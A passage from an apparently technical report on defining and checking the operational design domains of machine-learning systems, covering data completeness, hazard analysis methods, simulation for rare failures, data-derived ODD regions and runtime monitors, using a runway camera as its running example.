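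To check representativeness, the project compared the lengths of different phases of flight with target distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The companion paper reports that the test sometimes rejected data that looked like a good match, and that changing the significance level could change the result. Using a smaller data set was not a solution either, because the test is unreliable when expected counts are low.

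MLEAP, which ended in May 2024, was much broader. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed more than 80 references and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. Galibert and colleagues concluded that almost no tools exist specifically for completeness or representativeness, so developers have to adapt general measures, such as entropy or the similarity between samples. They identified more than 15 factors that influence the two properties, from the type of model to how people label the data, but found no method that could isolate even a few of them. Methods were reasonably well developed for classification but not for speech transcription.

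One of the trials shows how easily a count can mislead. It used 94,404,960 rows of data from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and sorted them by the distance between the aircraft:

| Distance | Class | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 ft | extreme risk | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 ft | high risk | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 ft | average risk | 0 | 0% |
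| above 2,000 ft | safe | 89,563,680 | 94.87% |

EASA's report first states that all four classes are present and gives the data the maximum score, but then lists no rows for the third class. It attributes the result to a poor choice of classes. The report leaves the classes unchanged because experts should define them from their knowledge of the risks, not redraw them after seeing the data. It presents the figures only as a demonstration of the method.

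Another possible explanation is that the rows came from a table with 39 fixed distances, since ACAS Xu stores its advice in tables of this kind. Each count is a multiple of 2,420,640, and the total is exactly 39 times that number, as we would expect from such a table. If the rows did come from one, the shares in the four classes would reflect where the engineers placed the table's points rather than how often drones come that close. The empty class could be harmless if the right advice changes smoothly between the neighbouring points, but otherwise it could be a real gap. Someone who understands the system would have to decide which.

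The MLEAP report advises developers to check the data before training and again afterwards, when the model's errors may reveal gaps that the ODD did not. It suggests that, as a reasonable first step, designers document how they assessed completeness and why they chose that method, so that experts can judge whether the work is sufficient.

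## Finding unsafe conditions that are missing from the description

All the checks so far start from an existing list of parameters. To improve that list, developers need to find parameters that nobody has named, such as the state of the painted markings on the runway. They also need to find dangerous values and combinations of the named parameters, such as a low sun over a wet runway. A simulator can do much of the work on named parameters because it can try millions of values. But it cannot vary something its programmers left out, so finding unnamed parameters depends mainly on people and on recordings of real operation.

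### Guide words

Since the 1970s, chemical plants and similar industries have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to find conditions that nobody has listed. A team of specialists goes through a system and combines each element with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe and the word "reverse", they ask what would happen if the liquid flowed backwards. They record the possible causes, the consequences and any safeguards.

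*CV-HAZOP*, a 2015 paper by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applied the method to computer vision. Their checklist follows light from its sources, through the air, to an object, into the camera and on to the algorithm. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine vision experts worked on it for a year and listed over 900 possible hazards. One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines the word "more" with the number of light sources to describe a scene where extra lights overexpose the image.

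A similar pass over the runway camera might produce these rows:

| Element | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | reverse | The sun is ahead of the aircraft instead of behind it | Glare hides the runway |
| Light sources | more | The wet surface reflects a second image of the sun | Part of the image is overexposed |
| Air | part of | Fog covers only the far half of the runway | The network puts the runway's end too close |
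| Runway | more | A parallel taxiway is also in view | The network reports the wrong strip |
| Markings | less | Rubber covers the paint | The network misses the touchdown zone |
| Lens | as well as | Drops remain on the glass after a shower | The image is blurred although the rain has stopped |
| Image | late | The image arrives half a second late | At 70 m/s, the reported position is 35 m out of date |

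The first row leads to the sun's direction, which the designers had left out of their description. A real team would not know in advance which conditions were missing, and many of its rows would not lead to one.

The method works well for a camera because light follows a short, physical path, and the team can list the elements along it more easily than all the conditions an aircraft might meet. But guide words help only with elements on the list, so a team that lists "runway" but not "markings" may never think of rubber covering the markings.

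*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results may be questionable if the study's boundary is vague or it uses too many or too few guide words. It also finds no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so success depends heavily on the analysts. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) addresses part of this problem with a method for choosing guide words for perception systems, illustrated by a partial analysis of a road vehicle. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts guide words written for software to a robot that assists with breast imaging, so that "wrong value" can mean excessive force as well as faulty data.

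A long list of hazards also requires a lot of testing. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses a version of the vision checklist with 1,470 entries and classes 954 as related to safety. It demonstrates its approach on eight kinds of image alteration, such as loss of focus.

### Commands that become unsafe

Some dangerous conditions do not affect the image. Analysts can look for them with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT for studying how the parts of a system control one another. They name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and consider four ways each command or report could cause a loss. They then work out which circumstances could lead to each of these.

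Suppose the camera sends the runway's position to a guidance computer, which steers the aircraft. The loss to prevent is a landing off the runway.

| How the report could cause a loss | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | Glare hides the runway close to the ground |
| It is present but wrong | The network reports a taxiway as the runway |
| It comes too early or too late | The aircraft leaves low cloud too near the runway to correct its course |
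| It stops too soon or remains in use too long | The computer keeps steering by the last known position after the network loses the runway |

A study of the camera alone would probably miss the combination in the last row, because wind does not make the image worse. But wind determines how dangerous it is when the network briefly fails to detect the runway. If this lasts three seconds while a gust pushes the aircraft sideways at 5 m/s, the aircraft drifts 15 m. The edge of a runway 45 m wide is only 22.5 m from the centreline.

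The same approach might have helped Cruise. An analyst who asks when a command to pull over would be unsafe has a good chance of thinking of a person under the car. This is easy to say after the accident, and no method guarantees that a team will think of the right circumstance.

### Checklists and shared blind spots

Checklists let a team use other people's experience. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list the operating conditions, objects and events, manoeuvres and fault-handling factors they have found relevant to driverless cars. An excerpt they published separately includes parades, funeral processions, farm animals, wind-blown objects and low-flying aircraft. A developer can go through such a list in an afternoon and record why each item does or does not apply. Koopman and Fratrik say that any such list is unlikely to be complete.

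Language models may also help identify missing unsafe conditions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) combines a language model with STPA, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) deals with hazard analyses that a language model also validates. To judge a model or a team of experts, developers need to know what share of the real hazards it finds. They could test a model on a system whose hazards are well known by withholding the list and counting how many the model identifies. Famous accidents would be a poor test because the model may have been trained on the accident reports.

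For a new system, nobody has the full list. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution works for hazards too. Two teams analyse the system separately. If one finds a hazards, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, then

total number of hazards ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are still missing.

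The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If there are 40 more hazards that no vision engineer would think of, both teams miss them, the overlap stays the same, and the estimate is still 100 when the true number is 140. Experts with the same training can therefore agree closely and miss the same hazards. Adding a pilot, an airport inspector and someone who repaints runways would probably help more than adding a third team of vision engineers.

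### Comparing a catalogue with recordings

Recordings of real operation do not depend on what experts expect. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes two types of coverage for driving data, both of which use a catalogue of scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in".

Type I coverage measures how well the collected scenarios cover the ODD. Developers attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle ahead in the left lane", and choose how many examples n they want for each combination of a tag and a category. If L is the set of tags, C the set of categories and N the number of examples of a combination, then

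Type I coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × |L| × |C|)

where the sum runs over all combinations. Because of the minimum, 10,000 examples of a common combination cannot make up for a shortage of a rare one.

Type II coverage compares the catalogue with the recordings instead. In its simplest form,

Type II coverage = (recorded moments that fit at least one category) / (all recorded moments)

Low Type II coverage means that much of what happened on the road is missing from the catalogue. Few other measures can reveal such omissions.

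De Gelder and colleagues tested both types of coverage on drone recordings of German motorways, which contained more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of the 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated one, and used ten categories and 18 tags. Type I coverage was 100% when each combination required at least ten examples. When the minimum is raised to 100, coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%. Nine of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 examples, and eight of those nine involve a lane change by the automated vehicle. The rarest combination has only 12 examples.

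Type II coverage was about 75%. In the other 25% of moments, either no vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle. According to the paper, adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%.

Because one extra category can raise the figure this much, developers can easily inflate it. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalogue with only the categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would cover every moment but describe almost nothing. False detections also raise the figure.

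A stricter version measures the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share reached 100% only within 10 m. At 15 m, some vehicles in traffic jams were missed, because the second vehicle ahead can be that close and no category included it. This looks like a real gap, since sudden braking by the second vehicle often makes the first one brake too.

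The designers of the runway camera could use Type II coverage to decide which recordings to watch. If they have 100 hours of recorded approaches and their catalogue accounts for 94 of them, an expert can view the other six, but must still recognise what is new in them. The method also cannot reveal conditions that never occurred during the recordings, or that the recordings do not show.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, adapt Type I coverage to the training data of a program that plans a car's path. They describe each scene by nine patterns, such as "approaches an intersection", and label any scene without one as unknown. The coverage of a scene is the number of similar training scenes divided by a target number, up to a maximum of 1. They then reduce it for complex scenes:

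competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

For example, a scene with half the desired number of examples and a complexity of 0.4 has a competence score of 0.3. Braat and colleagues report that the score correlates with the planner's performance. They assumed which nine patterns were relevant, so the score depends on another expert list.

### Revising the description and the scenarios together

Developers can also use invented scenarios to find gaps before they have any recordings. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, do this for farm machines. They derive a first ODD and a set of scenarios from the same intended use, compare the two, correct whichever is wrong, and repeat.

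A seven-layer model helps generate scenarios. Its layers are the ground, infrastructure, temporary changes, objects, weather and light, digital information, and the farming process. The model includes the farming process because farm machines change their own surroundings. For example, a harvester turns standing wheat into stubble, and a cultivator can raise enough dust to blind its own sensors.

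One of their two examples is a driverless tractor that cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling. Six scenarios led to several changes:

| Scenario | Change to the ODD |
|---|---|
| A field in the foothills of the Alps | Slopes of at most 10% |
| A pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field | No snow on the ground and no frozen soil |
| A very tall person stands behind crop residue | No people 2 m tall or taller |
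| Dense fog in Denmark | Visibility of at least 50 m |
| The variety of conditions across Europe | Fields in Germany only |

The snow-covered field shows how a gap can be hard to see in a list. The first ODD allowed snow already on the ground, which was easy to miss because the ODD excluded falling snow and so seemed to deal with winter.

Most of these changes narrow the ODD. That is reasonable for slopes, because a map can show them before the tractor starts. It does not work for tall people, whom the imagined software might mistake for trees. They could still enter the field after the ODD excluded them, and a tractor that made this mistake could not detect that it had left its ODD.

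Felske and colleagues consider the ODD verified once nobody can identify another scenario that would change it. By that rule, their example was probably not finished, because the last two scenarios still led to changes. As with singletons in Good-Turing estimation, frequent surprises suggest that more will come. The rule also depends on the imagination of whoever writes the scenarios. The paper describes its examples as highly simplified and includes no field test.

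### Searching a simulator for rare failures

Once the parameters have names, developers can search their values in a simulator. The simplest way is to draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in reality, and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, the relative error after n runs is about

1 / √(n × p)

For an error of 10%, n × p must be 100, so the developers need to observe about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run per second. Three methods can reduce the number of runs or find failures without estimating their probability.

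**Importance sampling** makes suspicious conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be how often conditions x occur in reality and q(x) how often the simulator produces them. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x)

where the sum includes only the runs that end in failure.

Suppose one approach in 1,000 has glare, and the camera fails on one in 1,000 of those and never otherwise. The true failure probability is one in a million. The designers put glare into half of the simulated approaches, so each failure in glare has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 200,000 runs, they can expect 100 failures:

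100 × 0.002 / 200,000 = 1 in a million

The relative error is again 10%, but they have used 500 times fewer runs.

Importance sampling works well for measuring a suspected danger but poorly for discovering a new one, because it saves simulations only if the designers guess correctly where the failures are. Suppose the camera also fails on one in a million ordinary approaches, which doubles the true probability to two in a million. The 100,000 simulated approaches without glare would contain 0.1 such failures on average. There is a 90% chance that none would occur, in which case the designers would report about half the true probability with an apparent error of 10%.

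**Subset simulation** does not need such a guess. Instead, it needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the lowest confidence with which the network detected the runway. The designers proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 approaches with realistic conditions.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest scores. The score that separates them from the rest is one that about one approach in ten falls below.
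3. Change the conditions of these 100 slightly and at random, and accept only changes that keep the score below that limit. The acceptance rule also has to preserve the realistic frequencies of the conditions.
4. Continue until there are 1,000 approaches below the limit, then again keep the worst 100.
5. Repeat until the limit reaches actual failure.

Each step reaches an event ten times rarer, so six steps reach a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The whole search takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs.

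With N approaches per step, each step adds 0.9 / (0.1 × N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. Six steps with N = 1,000 therefore give an error of √(54 / 1,000), or about 23%. To reach 10%, the designers need N = 5,400, which makes 29,700 runs in total. In practice they need more, because each approach is a small change from another one, so the results are not independent. If this tripled the squared error, they would need about 90,000 runs to reach 10%, over 1,000 times fewer than with plain sampling.

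The method works only if the score worsens gradually as conditions get closer to causing a failure. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway may be very confident, so a search for low confidence would move away from those failures. Scoring each approach by the error in the reported position would solve this problem. The search can also miss a second kind of failure if none of the first 100 approaches is near it.

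**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. The simulator runs in steps, and at each step a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, a flash of glare or noise in the image. The program receives a large reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance. It learns from earlier runs which choices bring the system closer to failure. With independent disturbances, it tries to maximise

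Σ ln P(disturbance at step t)

among sequences that cause a failure.

If each run is slow, even short sequences are too numerous to try them all. With four possible disturbances at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. Suppose two kinds of sequence make the camera fail. The first is three flashes of glare in a row, each with a probability of one in 100. Their combined probability is one in a million, and their log-probabilities sum to −13.8. The second is water on the lens, with a probability of one in 1,000, followed by a single flash. Its combined probability is one in 100,000, and its log-probabilities sum to −11.5. A successful search would report the second sequence because it is more likely.

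That result shows an engineer, step by step, how an accident could happen, but it does not give the overall failure probability. If the three flashes can occur in 40 slightly different ways and the wet lens in only one, the flashes cause four times as many failures, although each flash sequence is less likely. Adaptive stress testing also gives no error figure. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been too short.

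### Where the probabilities come from

All three methods require knowing how likely the simulated conditions are in reality, including how often they occur together. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a September 2026 technical report by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of ITPower Solutions, proposes a way to model these probabilities without measuring every combination of conditions.

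The developers start with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the ODD and their properties. They add how often each value of a property occurs by itself, using sources such as weather records. Then they describe how the properties depend on one another. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as "no snow when it is warm". Others are rough curves, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling, with a setting for how closely reality follows the curve.

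An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the individual frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible. If it snows in 5% of hours, 60% of hours are warm, and it never snows in warm hours, then it must snow in 12.5% of the cold hours. When a dependency is given as a curve, the algorithm minimises the average distance between the curve and the values that occur together. Developers can draw test conditions from the resulting distribution or use it to reweight older tests, much as in importance sampling.

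The model also determines how many tests to run. Suppose the failure probability must not exceed p₀, and the developers expect the true value to be about half of that. If they accept a 5% risk of each kind of wrong conclusion, the report's formula gives about 31.5 / p₀ tests. For a limit of one in a million, that is 31.5 million tests. The rule of three requires only about a tenth as many, but with this formula the system can still pass after several failures.

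The individual frequencies of two conditions do not determine how often they occur together. If the sun is low on one approach in ten and the runway is wet on one in seven, the two could coincide on anything from none to one in ten of all approaches. The earlier example assumed one in 1,000. The algorithm's figure depends on the dependency that somebody wrote down. If nobody links the low sun to the wet runway, the algorithm treats them as independent and produces one in 70. The method therefore makes a missing relation easier to correct, but does not find it.

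The report demonstrates the model on a simplified railway. The tracks have three to seven sections, with signals, a station, a wood and two roads that cross the line. The train and the cars move at constant speeds for set periods, and drivers do not slow down near a crossing, a dependency that matters to safety. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary version of the model to generate scenes for a prototype test of a railway object detector. Wiesbrock says that in his team's earlier experiments even rough statistical models did much better than combination testing. The model has not yet been tried in detail on a concrete AI system or compared with conventional methods.

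### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search for failures in a simulator tends to find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose 1% of the simulated approaches contain an unrealistic reflection, and the camera fails on half of those but on only one in 10,000 of the others. About 98% of the failures would then come from the faulty reflections. Developers therefore have to check the failures they find, for instance by having a pilot fly the same approach after a real shower while the camera only records. The search can also miss real failures. If simulated water reflects less light than real water, the glare may never cause a failure in the simulator, and checking the failures that were found would not reveal the omission.

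Simulators and data analyses are also limited by the features people give them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, observes that methods for grouping similar scenarios represent the possible scenarios well only if the features they compare are complete. The review also found that studies using accident reports and reconstructions did not explicitly discuss how much their methods covered.

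A simulator can still help to find a missing parameter if it varies conditions that the ODD leaves out. The designers of the runway camera could fix all six parameters and vary everything else. Suppose the camera then fails on 100 of 500 approaches with the sun ahead and on one of 500 with the sun behind. Because the six parameters are the same in every run, something else must explain the difference, and the sun's direction is an obvious candidate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* applies a similar idea to dividing an ODD into classes. It recommends that developers keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but acknowledges that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources.

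The comparison still covers only conditions the simulator can vary. If every simulated runway has clean paint, more runs will not show the effect of rubber deposits, so the designers will have to learn about it from guide words, a checklist or recordings of real landings.

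## Deriving the description from data and checking it in operation

Recordings of real operation can be used to derive the whole ODD, as well as to correct a list that experts wrote. Christensen and colleagues at DLR derive it this way mainly because relations between parameters are so hard to write down in advance. Their program, autoSAFE, draws a region around the conditions recorded in operation.

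### From recorded samples to a region

Each recorded sample is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, after all parameters have been put on a common scale. It has an affinity of 1 at its own position, and the affinity falls with distance like a bell curve:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Here xₖ is the value of parameter k in the condition to be judged, xᵢₖ is its value in sample i, and σᵢₖ sets how far the sample's influence reaches. The program then combines the affinities of all N samples:

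α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

If two samples have affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 at a given point, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Several nearby samples therefore support a condition more strongly than one does, but the combined affinity never exceeds 1.

The program sets each sample's reach from the data. The maximum reach is the median distance between neighbouring samples times √(ln N), where N is the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, that is about 2.6 times the median distance. Isolated samples get a shorter reach, so a single odd recording adds only a small region to the description.

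A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some recorded samples and sort them by affinity. If they accept wrongly excluding 1% of future samples and have held back 999, they use the tenth-lowest affinity as the threshold. The next sample is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 1%. A limit of one in a million would require 999,999 held-back samples. These limits hold only if future conditions come in the same mix as the held-back ones.

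Developers can add samples that they know lie outside the ODD and set a limit on the affinity at those points. The program finds the outside sample with the highest affinity, shortens the reach of the recorded sample that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside sample is below the limit. If each step halves σ², it squares the recorded sample's affinity at that outside sample. In the example above, 0.6 falls to 0.36, then 0.5 falls to 0.25, and after five steps the combined affinity is 0.08, below a limit of 0.1. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends, but it guarantees exclusion only at the outside samples.

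### Benchmarks and two collision-avoidance systems

autoSAFE was first tested on artificial regions with known boundaries and compared with other one-class methods, which also learn a region from examples of what belongs inside. The scores combine the precision and recall of the admitted points over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method, with 1,000 samples | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five parameters |
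|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

autoSAFE never came first, but it was always close to the best method. Its advantages are mostly for certification: the result does not depend on the order of the data, and the procedure for excluding known outside samples has a proof behind it. The convex hull did badly on the two discs because it also encloses the gap between them.

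The region with five parameters shows why the threshold needs calibration. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE admitted 86% of the points outside the true region. With calibrated thresholds, it admitted at most 6.4% of outside points in tests on three shapes, including this one.

The aviation case used VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, and a horizontal counterpart that advises them to turn. The researchers derived one region from 622,110 recorded states of the vertical system and another from 385,925 states of the horizontal one. They tested each region on a million points, some inside the known ODD and some outside.

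More than 99% of the points inside the regions belonged to the known ODDs. But at a threshold calibrated to exclude at most 10% of future samples, the regions contained only 59% of the test points that belonged to the vertical system's known ODD, and 46% for the horizontal system. This is consistent with the calibration, which applies only to samples like the recorded ones, because the recordings never reached large parts of the known ODDs. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 randomly chosen states gave the same recall (63%) as all 622,110, so more recordings of the same kind would not have helped much.

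The known ODDs in the aviation test were boxes, with no relations between parameters, so the test cannot show whether the method recovers such relations, which is its main advantage. The evidence for that comes from artificial shapes, such as a narrow diagonal band where one parameter's permitted values depend on the other. With 1,000 samples, the area shared by the derived and true regions was 92% of their combined area for a level band, but 74% for the steepest one. The bell curves can stretch only along the axes, so they fit a diagonal boundary less well.

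### What the convergence proof assumes

Christensen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the volume in which the derived region and the true one differ shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that:

- there are at least two parameters, and the true region is bounded and has a reasonably regular edge;
- the samples are independent and spread uniformly over the true region;
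- the program calibrates the reach as described above, and makes no adjustment for outside samples.

Recorded flights violate the second assumption because successive records from one flight are nearly identical and approaches cluster around common conditions. The assumption of uniform sampling also ignores the problem of rare combinations, since uniform samples would cover a low sun over a wet runway as densely as any other part of the region.

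Even with uniform samples, progress is slow when there are many parameters, because the typical distance between neighbouring samples shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N samples and n parameters. Halving that distance takes four times as many samples with two parameters, but 64 times as many with the runway camera's six. A small remaining volume can also contain much of the danger. For example, the glare can occur in only 32 of the camera's 2,112 cells.

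### Recorded is not the same as safe

A region drawn from data leaves out safe conditions that nobody has recorded, such as those in a season the data doesn't cover. Leaving them out is usually safe, but it makes the system less useful and causes more alarms.

The region can also include dangerous conditions in which, by chance, nothing went wrong. If the recordings contain 100 approaches with glare and the camera fails on 1% of such approaches, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it worked on all 100. The program would then treat them like any other samples. Even a recorded failure doesn't change the region unless somebody marks it as outside. In one experiment with VerticalCAS, the researchers marked 62,192 states this way, a tenth of the recordings, in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach.

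A parameter that nobody measured, such as the sun's direction, cannot appear in the region however many samples there are.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, and they want developers to use it alongside expert knowledge. Disagreements between the two may be the most useful output. A condition that the experts allow but the region excludes is either impossible or a gap in the data. A condition that the region includes but the experts exclude suggests that a range is wrong or that crews are flying beyond the limits.

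### Two kinds of monitor

Once the system is in service, an ODD monitor checks named parameters against their limits, while an out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) combined the two on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone had to abort its landing if a network detected people on the landing pad. The flight tests used puppets in place of people.

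The aircraft could fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 m and speeds up to 10 m/s. The monitor checked height and speed against the ODD's limits, and it also checked four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how disordered the image is) and the amount of edges. It compared these properties with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. The second comparison can detect an image that is within the fixed limits but brighter than almost all the training images.

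The runway study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used the same four properties for its detector. It added a third monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the network after it has processed the image. The network made an error on 20% of the 2,212 unaltered test images. The published shares of all images convert to these rates:

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
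|---|---|---|
| ODD limits on position and attitude | 77% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 80% | 19% |
| Activity inside the network | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

An alarm that rejected a fifth of the images at random would miss 80% of the errors and reject 20% of the correct results. By comparison, the out-of-distribution detector was almost useless on these images, and the ODD monitor was little better. The comparison is harsh on the ODD monitor, because rejecting an image from outside the ODD counts as a mistake if the network happened to get it right. The researchers also chose a simple detector to illustrate the principle.

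The detector reacted much more strongly to altered images. In light fog it missed 63% of the errors and rejected 41% of the correct results. In the heaviest fog it missed only 4% of the errors but rejected 94% of the correct results. The network was still right on 71% of those images. With the strongest noise the detector rejected everything. It was detecting unusual images rather than errors. The researchers accept frequent rejections in rare conditions but conclude that their monitors reject too much for use in a safety-critical system.

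### When every single value looks normal

Both kinds of monitor can miss a rare combination if they check one value at a time. A low sun and a wet runway are each within the camera's limits. An image with glare may be no brighter than one of a dry runway at noon, and no less colourful than one taken under cloud. Its brightness and colourfulness would then each pass, even if no training image had that combination.

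Machine-learning researchers call this problem compositional shift. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a combination as compositionally out-of-distribution if it never occurred in training but each of its values did. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses the example of water birds and land birds photographed against water or land. Training data with only three of the four combinations still includes both kinds of bird and both backgrounds.

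More sophisticated image detectors have trouble with such cases too. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that detectors which summarise the whole image tend to rely on a few prominent features, while those that judge small patches separately ignore how they fit together. A cup can pass for a basket because its parts look similar. Their method scores the appearance of each part and the arrangement of the parts, then adds the two scores. It reduced false positives by about 55% on a benchmark of similar bird species, but that benchmark tests subtle differences in appearance more than new arrangements.

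The VerticalCAS experiment provides better evidence on combinations. Its excluded region combines a height difference under 300 feet with a time under eight seconds. Each value is ordinary on its own, so a monitor that checked them separately would accept every state in the region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new test points in that region, while autoSAFE accepted 4.2% without outside samples and 0.55% with them. A joint check can therefore work very well, at least when four numbers describe the whole situation and somebody has already marked the dangerous region, but neither condition holds for glare in a camera image.

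Rarity also makes alarms less reliable. Suppose a detector catches 90% of approaches with glare and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one approach in 1,000 has glare, 100,000 approaches produce 90 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 is then genuine, and pilots may well start to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) makes the general point that a good monitor should intervene only when necessary, so that it improves safety without making the system less available.

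### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if something safer can take over. There are three main options:

- **Handover.** A person takes control. This requires someone who is ready and has time to understand the situation, so it may be impossible in the advanced automation that EASA's proposed third issue covers.
- **A safe stop.** A car can pull over, and an aircraft on approach can climb away and try again or land elsewhere. Stopping is not always safe, as the dragging accident and the blackout in San Francisco showed.
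- **A restricted mode.** The system continues with less authority or a simpler controller. Torens and colleagues describe a system by He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline. When its monitor detects that performance is getting worse, control can switch to another network or a conventional controller.

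The replacement must not share the weakness that triggered the alarm. A second network trained on the same images would probably fail in the same glare, but glare would not affect a radio landing aid.

Time is the other constraint. The distance an aircraft needs after the trouble begins is

distance = speed × (time to alarm + reaction time + manoeuvre time)

Suppose the alarm takes three seconds, the pilot needs eight to take over, and the climb takes five to establish. At 70 m/s, the aircraft travels 1,120 m in those 16 seconds. If the sun breaks through 2 km from the runway, the alarm comes early enough. If it breaks through at 800 m, the alarm is correct but too late, because the aircraft reaches the runway before the climb is established.

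Reducing false alarms makes this worse. Suppose the camera takes one image per second for a minute and the detector wrongly rejects 5% of images at random. Then 95% of approaches have at least one false alarm. Requiring three rejections in a row cuts that figure to about 0.7%, but it delays every genuine alarm by two seconds, or 140 m of travel. The true improvement would be smaller, because consecutive images look alike and false alarms come in clusters.

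Some monitors are therefore designed to warn earlier. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to leave its ODD from a sequence of observations. Christensen and colleagues suggest warning zones based on affinity, which falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones. Both should work better for gradual changes, such as thickening fog, than for sudden ones, such as the sun coming out from behind a cloud.

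In the air-taxi example, designers know when the system will leave its ODD, because the ODD ends at 20 m and every landing passes below that height. The aircraft has to determine whether the pad is clear before it gets there. Descending at 2 m/s, it then takes another ten seconds to touch down, during which a person could walk about 14 m onto the pad. The designers need to extend the network's ODD downwards, add another sensor or keep people away by other means.

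### Revising the description from field reports

Hawkins advises developers to review the ODD throughout the system's life and to add detail where experience shows it matters. For the camera, a crew might report that the runway disappeared from the display for four seconds. If an engineer compared the recording with the ODD and found every parameter within its range, that would suggest that the ODD lacks a parameter or relation, or that the network has a fault.

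Some changes show up only in large numbers of flights. If the share of wet runways rises from one in seven to one in two, no single approach looks unusual. But over 100 approaches, an engineer expecting about 14 wet runways, give or take seven, would find about 50. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring both individual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. Under EASA's objectives, as Christensen and colleagues quote them, applicants are to decide in advance which data to record, and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods.

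Reports are a biased sample because they come mostly from alarms and problems that somebody noticed. If the camera identifies the wrong strip with high confidence and the pilot corrects the course without thinking about it, the error may go unreported. Engineers therefore also need to examine a random sample of uneventful approaches.

A revised description reopens evidence that seemed settled, as these changes to the camera's ODD show:

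| Change | Effect on the data | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
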